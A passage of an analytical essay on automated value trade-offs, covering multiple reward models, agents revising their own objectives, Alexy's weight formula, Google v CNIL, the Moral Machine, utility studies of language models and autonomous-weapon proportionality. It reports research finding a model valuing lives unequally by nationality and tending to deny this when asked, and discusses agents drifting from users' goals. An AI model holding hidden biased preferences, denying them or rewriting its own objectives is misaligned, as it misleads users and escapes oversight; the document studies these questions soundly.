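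Wang proposes an agent with several reward models, each weighting the objectives slightly differently. If every model ranks the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If every model scores the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If the models' rankings differ, the choice is hard. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a conflicted person to a jury whose members each hold a permissible ranking.

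For simple weighted sums, using several models gives the same results as using a range of weights. The difference between two options' totals is linear in $w$, so models at 1/3 and 2/3 agree exactly when every weight in between does. Wang stresses that the models don't represent uncertainty about a correct set of weights, because no such set exists. But the models' disagreement looks the same whether the developers believe this or just haven't found the right weights. Developers should record which is the case, since more research could help only if correct weights exist. Wang explores the proposal only conceptually and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

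### Letting the agent change its objectives

Recognising a hard choice doesn't settle it. Like Chang, Wang thinks people can settle it themselves by deliberating until they prefer one option. The example is a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between fighting the Nazis with the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. By deciding what mattered more to him, he would also have changed who he was. An AI agent could do something similar only by changing its own objectives. Some systems already adjust their reward models, but people design the limits, and the adjustments serve those people's purposes.

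Even if agents could do more, Wang sees several reasons not to let them. An agent that revises its objectives may end up pursuing goals its users don't share, and its decisions would become harder to explain. People may also want to reserve some decisions about values for themselves. An agent needs to make only limited changes to its objectives to settle a hard choice, but Wang doubts that anyone can easily distinguish these from dangerous ones.

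In the delisting case, an agent might settle one request by raising the weight of privacy from 0.55 to 0.65. It would then remove the link for every later request with the same scores, even though it had shown the dated link to everyone who asked the week before. Keeping the weight within the range developers consider permissible wouldn't prevent this, since both weights could fall within that range.

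### A coin, a default or a person

A program that doesn't revise its objectives can pick at random, follow a default or refer the case to a person. Baum and colleagues end their robot's procedure with a random pick among the options that come out equally strong. This takes no time and gives people with identical requests the same chance, but not the same result. It also gives people a reason to try again, because someone who submits a request three times has a seven in eight chance of winning at least one coin toss. A program can prevent this by storing the first result and reusing it.

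Wang thinks randomisation partly releases an agent from accountability, because it cuts the link between the agent's internal state and its actions. The company that chose to use a lottery is still accountable for that choice, but a requester who loses learns little from being told that the outcome was random. That may be acceptable when choosing between two holiday destinations, but it is harder to defend in a custody case.

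A default, such as keeping the link with its date unless another option clearly wins, is just as fast and treats identical requests identically. But it settles every unresolved case in favour of the same option. If a tenth of Google's roughly 1,750 addresses a day were unresolved, that would be about 64,000 cases a year. People can at least see the default and challenge it. Sanderson and colleagues recommend that organisations justify and document how they resolve such trade-offs, which is easier for one default than for thousands of separate decisions. The default also has to be safe, and stopping may not be safe for a car on a motorway.

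Referral takes the most time. Reviewing 175 unresolved addresses a day at 15 minutes each would take about 44 hours of work. Wang points out that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would defeat its purpose and create new dangers. Reviewers may also disagree with each other or with themselves. Benavoli and colleagues note that someone forced to choose between incomparable options may choose at random and reverse the choice later. These choices then make the person look irrational in the data a program learns from.

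A reviewer can give reasons for the decision and answer for it if they have the time and authority to disagree with the program. It helps if the program shows them the remaining options and the weights under which each would come out best, instead of a recommendation they only have to approve.

For delisting, a mixture seems best. The program can show the dated link while a reviewer considers the request, since the search engine can remove the link later. But the cost of reviewers gives a company a reason to narrow the range of weights until few cases need review. Pan and colleagues measured the effect of such narrowing on HUMAINE, a dataset of human ratings. Adding declared assumptions about the weights let them decide an extra 2.5% of comparisons. Those extra verdicts contradicted the human rater's overall judgment 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% where one option was at least as good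 on every criterion.

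## Weights that differ between cultures

A developer who declares some weights permissible has to get them from somebody, and people in different countries may choose different weights. Suppose the old offence in the delisting case was slightly more serious, so that keeping the link is a moderate loss for the requester's privacy and removing it is a moderate loss for public access. To decide whether the search engine may keep the link, we put privacy in the numerator of Alexy's fraction, because it is now the principle that keeping the link would interfere with. If the result is above 1, the search engine must remove the link.

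In a society that gives privacy an abstract weight of 4 and access one of 2, the quotient is

$$\frac{2 \cdot 4}{2 \cdot 2} = 2$$

and the program removes the link. If the society swaps the two weights, the quotient is 1/2 and the link stays. The facts and the grades are the same in both cases.

Grading each interference on three levels gives nine combinations. The two societies agree in only two of them, where one interference is serious and the other light. They reach opposite verdicts in three, and in the other four, one society has a tie and the other has a winner.

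Culture can also change the grades. In a country where a conviction shames the whole family, keeping the link may be a serious interference with privacy instead of a moderate one. With equal abstract weights, that gives 4/2 = 2, the same result as before. The formula multiplies intensity by abstract weight, so a moderate interference with a principle of weight 4 counts as much as a serious interference with a principle of weight 2. Someone who sees only the decisions can't tell whether two societies value privacy differently or suffer differently from losing it. The difference matters to developers because evidence about what happens to people with convictions might settle a dispute about harm, but probably not one about importance.

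A society may also recognise a value that the developers never listed. If family reputation counts separately and keeping the link interferes with it lightly, then with all abstract weights at 1, the numerator rises from 2 to 3 and a tie becomes a decision to remove the link. Omitting the value has the same effect as setting its weight to zero, even though no one decided to do that.

### Susi's formula and the debate with Alexy

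The legal scholar Mart Susi thinks one right can have several abstract weights at once. He defended this view in a dispute with Alexy that began in *Internet and human rights law*, a 2019 special issue of the European Law Journal, and continued in a book.

The dispute is about a formula Susi designed for private companies that must balance rights online. In *The Internet Balancing Formula* (2024), he divides a number for the right to privacy by a number for freedom of expression. Seven inputs determine the two numbers: internet vulnerability, the degree of interference with privacy, time, public interest, whether the person is a public figure, how the publisher obtained the information, and empathy. Susi claims that the formula makes such balancing more transparent and less arbitrary.

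Alexy regards Susi's internet balancing formula as completely different in kind from his own weight formula. According to *Robert Alexy's Views on the Internet Balancing Formula* (2024), the weight formula can leave all questions of substance to legal argument, but rational balancing online needs solid substantive input from the start. He therefore accepts that Susi's formula has to be particular and concrete. His main criticisms concern two of its inputs, internet vulnerability and empathy. Internet vulnerability presumably stands for the additional harm that information can do once it is online. If so, the formula may count that harm twice, because the degree of interference should already reflect it.

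In *Reply to Alexy Critique* (2024), Susi traces his disagreement with Alexy to the assumption that a right has only one abstract weight at any given time. Susi rejects this assumption for three reasons. First, an abstract weight can come from explication (roughly, clarifying what the right already means) or from the ideal dimension of human rights, and the two sources may give different weights. Second, abstract weight and intensity of interference depend on each other. Third, human rights continue to develop.

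The second reason fits the arithmetic above, where raising the abstract weight had the same effect as raising the intensity. This shows only that the two are hard to separate from outside, not that privacy has two weights.

If privacy had weights of both 2 and 4, and access had a weight of 2, the formula would produce both a tie and a removal for the same pair of moderate interferences. A court has to choose one result, so Alexy has good reason to insist on a single weight within one legal system. His objection is weaker for a company that works under many legal systems, since each system can have its own single weight for privacy. None of Susi's three reasons is specifically about culture, but his conclusion describes that company's situation rather well.

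Susi wants to add empathy in stalemates and difficult cases, and he accepts the label "irrationality thesis" for this. A human reviewer can feel sorry for a requester, but a program would need a number for that sympathy, and people in different places may well feel sorry for different requesters. In *The Debate*, Susi responds to other critics and argues that decisions about online content look less legitimate than they are when people judge them only by offline standards.

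### Google v CNIL

The Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide where one society's balance between privacy and access to information should apply. In May 2015 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, ordered Google to apply successful delisting requests to every version of its search engine. Google removed the links only from its versions for EU member states. It later offered to also block them for anyone searching from the requester's country, whichever version they used. The CNIL considered this insufficient and fined Google €100,000 in March 2016. Google challenged the fine, and France's highest administrative court referred the question to the Court of Justice.

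In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the CJEU started from a rule it had set in 2014. The requester's rights generally override the public's interest in finding the information by searching for the requester's name, unless there are particular reasons to the contrary, such as the requester's role in public life. In Alexy's terms, this looks like a higher abstract weight for privacy. If so, equal weights for privacy and access to information would give access too much weight, at least in the EU.

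The court accepted that worldwide delisting would protect requesters best, because a search made outside the EU can immediately affect someone living in the EU. It also thought the EU legislature could require worldwide delisting. But many other countries do not recognise a right to delisting, or approach it differently, and the balance between privacy and freedom of information "is likely to vary significantly around the world". The legislature had struck that balance only for the EU. The court concluded that EU law doesn't oblige Google to delist worldwide.

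Inside the EU, a successful request should in principle apply in all member states. But the court said that the public's interest in information may vary between states, so the result of the weighing isn't necessarily the same everywhere. One reason is that each state makes its own exemptions for journalism. To handle such differences, EU law has one national authority draft a decision and gives the others four weeks to raise reasoned objections. If the drafting authority rejects an objection, a European board makes a binding decision. The authorities can therefore settle a case without agreeing on how much privacy matters in general.

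Under the last part of the judgment, however, EU law does not prohibit worldwide delisting, so a national authority may order it after weighing the two rights by its own national standards. A French authority could then determine what people in Brazil find when they search for a French name, and the judgment doesn't require it to consider how Brazilians would weigh the two rights.

Google told the court that its search engine now chooses a national version by the user's apparent location, so it can easily apply different weights in different countries. This does not settle whose weights should apply when the requester and the searcher live in different countries. Under the judgment, the searcher's location determines which weights apply, so a requester in Lyon has to accept whatever an employer in Toronto can find.

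### The Moral Machine

The court gave no figures for how much the balance varies. The best-known attempt to measure such differences is about automated driving. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports on an online game in which a vehicle can't avoid an accident and the player chooses who dies. The game went online in June 2016, eventually appeared in ten languages, and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

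Players see 13 dilemmas in a session. One is completely random, and the other 12 are two for each of six contrasts: women and men, young and old, fit and less fit, high and low social status, humans and pets, and more and fewer lives. The software also randomly varies whether the car has to swerve to spare a group, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. That makes nine factors and about 26 million possible dilemmas. Because the features vary at random, Awad and colleagues could estimate the effect of each one averaged over all the others.

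The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones. One of the two groups always survives, so players spared the young in roughly three out of four such dilemmas. Players had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status.

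To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 that had at least 100 respondents and grouped them by the similarity of their preferences. Three clusters emerged:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories once under French leadership.

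The preferences for the young and for people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern players also favoured women and fit people more strongly than players elsewhere did, and had a weaker preference for humans over pets. All three clusters had about the same weak preference for pedestrians over passengers and about the same moderate preference for people who cross legally.

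These descriptions are relative. Before grouping the countries, the researchers rescaled every preference to have the same spread across countries, which makes a small difference look as large as a big one. The Eastern cluster's preference for the young is weak compared with that of other countries, which does not mean that players there would rather save the old. In the charts that compare countries, the preferences for the young and for more lives mostly lie between about 0.4 and 0.6, meaning that players choose the favoured group about 70% to 80% of the time.

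Two countries can both prefer to spare larger groups and younger people, yet disagree when those preferences conflict. Suppose players in one country spare the larger group 80% of the time and the younger group 70% of the time, and in another country the percentages are reversed. A car must hit either one child or two old people. In the first country, the odds are 4 to 1 for sparing the larger group and 7 to 3 for sparing the younger group. If the two preferences combine as they do in the choice model that Goodman mentions, dividing the first odds by the second gives odds of 12 to 7 for sparing the two old people, so 63% of players would spare them. In the second country, 63% would spare the child.

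### What the game can and can't measure

The sample is the obvious weakness, because players found the website themselves and so don't represent their countries. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the results as decisive, but they note that the clusters largely match established maps of cultural values. Players in countries culturally closer to the United States also make choices more like those of Americans, with a correlation of 0.49. The reported correlations between the preferences and national characteristics range from 0.29 to 0.5. This makes it unlikely that the differences are noise, but even a rank correlation of 0.5 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the rankings.

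Chance alone can distort the results for countries with few participants. The smallest sample was 101 people. If each of them played one session and answered every dilemma independently, their country's preference for the young would be based on about 200 decisions, with a margin of error of about ±0.12, more than half the distance between 0.4 and 0.6. The largest national sample was 448,125 people, more than 4,000 times as many, so the worldwide figures mostly reflect the countries where the game was popular.

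Another objection is that the game forces people to choose between lives on grounds they may reject, such as social status. The random design partly addresses this, because someone who ignores status and always lets the car drive straight on will spare the higher-status person about half the time, and so adds nothing to the measured preference. But players who did consider status were never asked whether a car should be allowed to do so. A person can feel drawn to saving the doctor and still want the law to forbid cars from choosing by status, as the German driving rules forbid distinctions by age.

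The results don't provide weights for a vehicle either. Every death in the game is certain, and there is never any doubt about whether a person is a child or an adult. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. A planner such as the Munich one works with tiny probabilities of injury, and the game doesn't measure how much additional risk to an adult people would accept for a slightly lower risk to a child.

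### Implied weights in language models

A language model's verdicts may imply weights even when developers give it none. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure these weights. They described 500 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they preferred, requiring the answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the questions, which gave them a probability for each preference.

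They then fitted a utility to each outcome, on the assumption that it varies randomly around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The probability that a model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 50% when the means are equal and approaches 100% as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Such utilities predicted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic, with $x$ preferred to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$.

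To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives $N$ and fitted a curve for each country $X$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln(N) + b_X$$

OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned one life in Japan the same utility as roughly ten in the United States. It also ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese ones and Chinese lives above American ones. Mazeika and colleagues add that asking the model directly about such preferences may produce a denial.

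The ten-to-one figure is easy to misread because it depends on how strongly the model's preferences respond to the number of lives, as well as on how much they favour one country. If the slope $a$ is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is $e^{(b_{Japan} - b_{US})/a}$. Suppose $b$ is 0.23 higher for Japan and the two variances add up to 1. The model then prefers the Japanese lives in 59% of comparisons between equal numbers, which is a mild bias. The exchange rate is 1.26 to 1 if $a$ is 1, and 10 to 1 if $a$ is 0.1. The bias towards Japan is the same in both cases, but with the smaller slope the model's preferences hardly depend on whether one person lives or ten. That would be a serious defect in a program that weighs lives, though a different one from valuing an American life at a tenth of a Japanese one.

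The wording of the questions may matter too. In the prompt, the options are presented as observations about the world, and the question is which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. The same news about lives could imply different things about the world depending on the country, so the answer doesn't necessarily reflect how much the model values a life there.

Forced-choice tests can also hide the fact that a choice is hard. A model that always answers "A" picks each option 50% of the time once the researchers have swapped the order, and so does a model that is indifferent or considers the options on a par. Larger models gave more decisive answers, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a sign of more complete preferences. This might worry someone who believes in parity, because a model with a preference about everything has no way to report that two options are on a par.

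The fitted utilities also don't always predict what a model does. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. The study is from early 2025, so newer models may have quite different exchange rates.

Larger models' utilities resemble each other, which is probably the most important finding for a company with users in many countries. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the resemblance comes from training on overlapping text. If they are right, switching to another supplier's model won't change the weights much, and developers in very different societies may adopt similar weights without having chosen them.

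Studies such as *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) and *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) have also put the Moral Machine's questions to language models in other languages. The second used every language that a machine translation service supports, from Malay to Zulu. This tests whether a model's answers depend on the language of the question, which they shouldn't if the user's country is the same. But it is a poor substitute for asking about cultures, because countries in different clusters can share an official language, as Canada (Western) and France (Southern) share French. A mistranslated word could also be mistaken for a moral difference.

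### Combining the weights of several societies

Suppose a company has reliable figures for how three countries of equal size weigh privacy against access. Country A gives privacy four times the weight of access, while B and C give privacy half the weight of access. The interferences with privacy and access are both moderate, so the ratio of the weights decides the case.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
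|---|---|---|
| Local weights | 4 in A, 1/2 in B and C | A removes the link, B and C keep it |
| A's weights everywhere | 4 | Remove |
| Average of privacy ÷ access | (4 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 1.67 | Remove |
| Average of access ÷ privacy | (1/4 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1.42 | Keep |
| Geometric mean | (4 · 1/2 · 1/2)^(1/3) = 1 | Tie |
| Vote by country | 1 for removal, 2 against | Keep |

The two ordinary averages contradict each other although they use the same figures, because averaging ratios favours whichever value is in the numerator. The geometric mean avoids this, and Mazeika and colleagues use it to combine exchange rates from several models. But here it produces a tie between privacy and access, although none of the three countries considers them equally important. It also rewards exaggeration. If A's government reports a ratio of 16 instead of 4, the geometric mean rises to 1.59 and the link disappears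 everywhere.

Exaggeration doesn't help in a vote, since A has one vote however strongly it feels. The other side of this is that two countries with mild preferences can always outvote one that cares a great deal. If the countries differ only in how much privacy counts against access, votes at least give consistent results, because every vote between two options goes the way of the country with the middle ratio. With a third value this can fail. Suppose each country cares most about a different value, and they rank three options as follows:

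- A prefers removal to the dated link and the dated link to a link on the second page of results.
- B prefers the dated link to the second page and the second page to removal.
- C prefers the second page to removal and removal to the dated link.

Removal then beats the dated link by two votes to one, the dated link beats the second page, and the second page beats removal.

Mazeika and colleagues propose a citizens' assembly chosen by lottery to represent the population. Training a model to match the assembly's preferences reduced the model's political bias, including in new scenarios. But the assembly was simulated, with citizen profiles drawn from American census data. Although simulated citizens can stand in for a survey, they can't give anyone permission, and even a real American assembly would have no authority in Indonesia.

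Local weights avoid this arithmetic, but they suit a search engine better than a car. A car that followed the Moral Machine's clusters would start to favour women more strongly when it crossed from Germany into France. Values also vary within countries, so a company needs a method for handling those differences too. A national weight for privacy can leave a large minority as dissatisfied as a foreign weight would.

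### Disagreement and error

Differences like these don't show that no set of weights is correct, though people often take them as evidence of it. Some of the differences may not even be about values. Awad and colleagues found that players from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who cross illegally. They presume that these players are used to people breaking rules without much punishment. Crossing on red is perhaps also less reckless where everyone does it and drivers expect it. Players everywhere could then agree that careless people have a weaker claim to protection, and differ only about who is careless.

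Other differences look more like symptoms of injustice. Players from countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status people more strongly. The preference for sparing women was weaker in countries where women have worse prospects of health and survival. A developer who adopted these weights out of respect for local culture would make the car treat poor people worse in countries where they are already more disadvantaged.

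Disagreement over privacy and access is more plausibly a case where neither side is wrong. If the two values are sometimes on a par, or if it is vague which matters more, several ratios between their weights may be permissible, and a legislature can choose one of them for its own country. Alexy's shared point of view also allows for this, because judges in two countries who ask what matters under their own constitutions are answering different questions.

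Someone who thinks no weights are correct still needs an argument for using local ones, because "every society should use its own weights" is itself a rule for all societies and as open to challenge as any other. The CJEU limited delisting to the EU because the legislature had not struck a balance for the rest of the world or set up a procedure for cooperating with other countries on one. The court did not rely on the rule that every society should use its own weights, or suggest that the EU's balance was merely a local preference.

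The same reasoning applies to a company convinced it has found the correct weights. Even if Google is right that an old criminal conviction matters less than voters in some country believe, those voters could still object that nobody gave Google the decision. A company needs no permission to exclude weights that no government could authorise, such as a discount on lives by nationality. But to set the ratio between privacy and access, it needs a law, or at least a procedure that lets the people affected object, and outside the EU it will often have neither.

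## The objection that relevant factors have no end

Even if a legislature settled how much privacy counts against access to information, the delisting program could still get a request wrong because its data omitted an appeal court's decision to quash the conviction. The developers can add a field for quashed convictions, but the next requests may come from someone who shares a name with the offender and someone whose violent former partner is searching for them. Critics conclude that no list of factors is ever complete, so nobody should rely on a formula that requires a complete list.

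### Three claims in one objection

The objection combines three claims that need different answers.

According to this objection, infinitely many features of a case could count for or against a decision, so any finite list that developers write leaves some of them out.

The objection claims that features interact, so that one can change how another counts. The accuracy of a report usually counts for keeping it in the search results, but if the report gives the requester's home address, accuracy makes it more dangerous. A developer who has listed thirty yes-or-no factors therefore can't consider them one at a time. They combine into $2^{30}$ = 1,073,741,824 cases, and someone who spent one second on each would need 34 years. But this is the worst case, in which all thirty factors can interact at once. If factors interact only in pairs, there are 435 pairs, which a small team could look through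 in a few days.

According to the regress claim, every grade rests on reasons that somebody has to weigh. A reviewer who rates the requester's loss of privacy as moderate has already compared how minor the offence was with how likely an employer is to hold it against the requester. If a second formula makes this comparison, its inputs need grades too.

### The frame problem, holism and open texture

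People often call the endless list of relevant factors the frame problem, after what was originally a much narrower difficulty in AI. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove formally that one person could get into conversation with another by phone. They had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With $n$ actions and $m$ facts, they might need $mn$ such statements, so ten actions and thirty facts would take 300. Logicians have since dealt with most of this by letting a program assume that a fact stays the same unless something is known to change it.

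Philosophers gave the name to the broader problem of how a reasoner can leave out what is irrelevant without examining it first. Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) describes robots that must rescue a spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The first robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, without realising that the bomb on the same wagon will come along. The second works out the consequences of its actions one by one, including whether moving the wagon will change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes before it finishes. The third can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it runs out of time while listing those to ignore.

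In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), the philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues for holism about reasons, the view that a feature which is a reason in one case may be no reason, or even an opposite reason, in another, depending on how it interacts with other features. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same way. For instance, an extorted promise gives no reason to act.

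A formula with fixed weights assumes the opposite view, atomism, on which a reason counts for the same amount everywhere. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, take a position in between, on which each reason has a default weight that other facts can raise, lower or cancel. In their example, someone has promised their mother to eat a piece of cake but could give it to a hungry niece. The promise and the pleasure of eating the cake each count 2 in favour of eating it. The niece's hunger counts 3 in favour of giving it to her and her pleasure counts 2, but her theft of a toy earlier that day counts 3 against. Simple addition gives eating the cake a total of 4 and giving it away a total of 2.

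If the toy was really hers, the reason against giving her the cake disappears, and giving it to her wins by 5 to 4. Who owns the toy is not a reason to eat or give away cake, so nobody would list it as one, but it changes the result.

Default weights make interactions more manageable. With thirty factors, a weight for each factor and an adjustment for each pair come to 465 numbers, whereas a separate verdict on every case would take more than a billion. But somebody has to discover which facts change which weights.

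The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart came close to all three claims in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park and asks whether it applies to a child's electric toy car. The people who made the rule were thinking of ordinary traffic and hadn't imagined this case, so they never decided whether quiet in the park matters more than the children's fun. Hart calls this feature of rules open texture, a term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. He thinks legislators could settle every case beforehand only if the world had finitely many features and they knew all the ways those features could combine.

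Hart also describes a regress, in which rules of interpretation can reduce the doubt about what counts as a vehicle but can't remove it, because their own general words need interpretation. He didn't conclude that rules are useless, because many cases are plain, such as whether a lorry is a vehicle.

Alexy's formula needs no list of combinations because the person who assigns the grades accounts for interactions. A judge grades the interference separately in each case, so the same insult can be serious in one magazine article and moderate in another. This works well for a judge, but in a program something has to produce the grade, so the problem of interactions becomes the regress.

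### Proportionality in armed attack

The objection's most serious use is in the debate about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Lawyers also call this rule proportionality, although it covers only the last step of the proportionality test that constitutional courts use.

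The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023), a submission to a United Nations committee, says that developers can't currently program AI to evaluate the "infinite number of possibilities" in a conflict zone. It concludes that autonomous weapons can't judge proportionality accurately or abort an attack when they should. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* makes the same argument about the right to life, which permits killing only as a necessary, proportionate last resort.

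Taken literally, the argument would also imply that a thermostat cannot work, because a room can have infinitely many temperatures. Yet a thermostat handles all of them with a single comparison. The number of possible situations matters only if they differ in ways that should change the decision.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, also says that the relevant circumstances can vary infinitely, but its examples make the objection much stronger. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected if the motive is personal gain, but not while doing it to help the enemy. A soldier laying down a weapon to surrender may look to a sensor like one preparing to fire. States have not agreed on a sign of surrender either. Belgium and France, among others, regard a white flag as one,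 while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. These examples are mostly about interactions between factors and open texture, and they would remain difficult even if the number of possible situations were finite.

### What a machine would have to judge

Zając (2023) divides the judgment of proportionality into three tasks that different people can handle: estimating the harm to civilians, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive.

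Zając thinks software can estimate direct harm, because this is largely a matter of physics, and militaries already use programs for it. Indirect harm is more controversial. If an attack on a bridge also cuts off a city's electricity, people may die because they can't charge their phones to call an ambulance. He insists that such deaths count, and wants planners to record the location of essential infrastructure beforehand.

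Military advantage is harder to put into numbers because it depends on the wider plan. Whether the harm is excessive is hardest, since there is no common unit, and an exact answer can seem absurd. Zając says we would think someone insane who accepted making seven families homeless to save a life but refused at eight. He doesn't expect machines to make this judgment without human-level intelligence. His three solutions therefore either avoid it or leave it to people:

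- Commanders use the weapon only where no civilians are present.
- For one specific target, a commander decides in advance how much harm would be excessive. The machine estimates the harm and compares it with that limit. The commander's decision is valid only for a short time, usually hours or perhaps a day.
- For a whole class of military equipment in one sector of the front, commanders set a limit and revise it every few days. Critics call this putting a "price tag" on each class of target.

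The price tags are the most vulnerable to this objection. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso rejects them because they trivialise proportionality by reducing it to quantities. Zając replies that people can agree that some amounts of harm are clearly excessive even if they can't name an exact limit. He adds that such a limit ignores any extra military value a target has in a particular battle, so the machine would be more restrained than a person who knew about it.

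This second reply is a good one, because it considers the direction of the error an omission causes, as well as its size. But Zając also mentions omitted facts that make the limit too high. If the enemy has abandoned the equipment or is about to surrender, an attack achieves little. He answers that people make these mistakes too. That is true of a commander who hasn't been told, but a soldier near an abandoned vehicle may notice that it is empty.

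### The law as three inequalities

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers go further in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (2022), which expresses several legal tests as formulas for a hypothetical system. If $IH$ is the incidental harm to civilians and $MA$ the military advantage, an attack is proportionate when

$$\frac{IH}{MA} \le p$$

This resembles Alexy's quotient, with a threshold $p$ in place of 1. The law sets no value for $p$, and Kwik and colleagues don't give one. The value also depends on the units, because a developer who halves every number for military advantage has to double $p$ to keep the same verdicts. Zając quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who would trade soldiers' lives against enemy civilians' lives at roughly one to one, but denies that killing 101 civilians to save 100 soldiers is necessarily disproportionate. A program needs an exact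 number, and the Israeli lawyers who judged a planned killing probably wouldn't have agreed on one.

The other two formulas show how easily formalising a legal rule changes it. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, commanders must choose the one that endangers civilians least. The formula selects the first of two options if the advantages are similar and the first causes less harm, and otherwise selects the second. If the advantages are very different, the legal rule does not apply, but the formula, read literally, selects the second option only because it comes second.

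Commanders must also minimise harm to civilians as far as feasible. Kwik and colleagues express this duty as choosing the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. An option with a harm of 4 and an advantage of 100 then ranks above one with a harm of 1 and an advantage of 20, although it does four times the harm. They rightly argue that commanders may reject a precaution that sacrifices too much advantage, but the ratio makes this trade-off automatic.

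The proportionality test uses only two quantities, but producing them still involves the endless list of relevant factors. Kwik and colleagues suggest that human annotators could give each possible result of an action a number for every value, such as the lives of civilians, and that a program could learn to predict these numbers. Factors that the annotators don't see in the description of a result can't affect their numbers. The legal tests are transparent, as Kwik and colleagues intended, but most of the judgment happens before the tests are applied.

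### The commander's assessment before deployment

Rebecca Crootof questions whether anyone needs a complete list. In *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2015), she responds to a writer who believed that autonomous weapons could comply with the law only if they were programmed with a response to every possible situation. She argues that the law doesn't demand this of any weapon, and that a human commander must decide whether using the weapon is lawful, given what is known at the time. If the weapon attacks only a certain type of military object, within a limited area and period, the commander can assess its possible actions beforehand without knowing which objects it will attack.

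Rieke Arendt disagrees in a later Völkerrechtsblog post with the same title (2015). She calls a weapon autonomous only if it has some freedom to choose targets, and she argues that the legal duties then fall partly on the system. Since nobody has found a way to quantify the final weighing, such a system may carry out only attacks that are unlikely to harm civilians. This is the same practical limit as in the first of Zając's solutions.

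The ICRC insists that the duties always fall on people. Its standard for commanders is stricter than Crootof's post suggests. They must make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and the whole period, and allow for all relevant changes that are reasonably foreseeable. The ICRC thinks they can do this only if strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings keep the number of possible outcomes small. It therefore uses the objection to argue for limits on most autonomous weapons and a ban on those that target people or behave unpredictably.

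### Five replies

Defenders of formulas can point out that people also decide on finitely many factors. Soldiers in combat know little about the wider plan, and Zając thinks a typical reason for destroying a tank is simply the fear that it will kill them. A judge doesn't consider infinitely many facts either. Completeness is therefore an unreasonable standard, but people still have one advantage. They can consider a new factor when it comes up, as the keeper of Hart's park can when a child arrives with a toy car, while a program may be limited to the factors already on its list.

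Procedure can limit what a decision-maker has to consider. In war, the military advantage weighed against civilian harm must be concrete and direct, which excludes speculation, and a court later judges a commander by the information available at the time. The limits on which civilian harm counts are looser. According to the ICRC, indirect harm counts however far away or late it occurs, if it was foreseeable. A search engine could consider only what requesters write in the form. Such limits are fair to the decision-maker, but they don't make the decision right for someone whose interests never came up, such as a member of the public who would have wanted to find the report.

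A default can also stand until somebody shows an exception. McCarthy used this idea in his later work on circumscription, a method for assuming that the only obstacles are the known ones. For example, a reasoner can assume that a boat can cross a river unless there is information about a leak or missing oars, so nobody has to list everything that could be wrong with the boat.

This works well when mistakes are reversible and someone can object. If the search engine removes a link by default, a newspaper can complain and get it back. When a weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, the civilian can't object in time, so the default has to favour restraint. The law presumes that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt. The legal philosopher Adil Haque, whom Zając quotes, goes further and would permit only attacks that are clearly proportionate.

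Learned systems don't need a list of rules or weights, but they need examples that cover the important combinations of features. Suppose two features each occur in 1% of requests, independently of each other. Among 100,000 labelled requests, about ten will have both. If a third independent feature is equally rare, probably no request will have all three. The system also needs inputs that contain the relevant facts, and labels from people with good judgment. Zając doubts that military ethicists and lawyers could currently supply enough properly solved cases. Alcaraz and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate weights and keeps those that best fit known verdicts. This estimates how much the reasons in a case weigh, but somebody must identify those reasons first.

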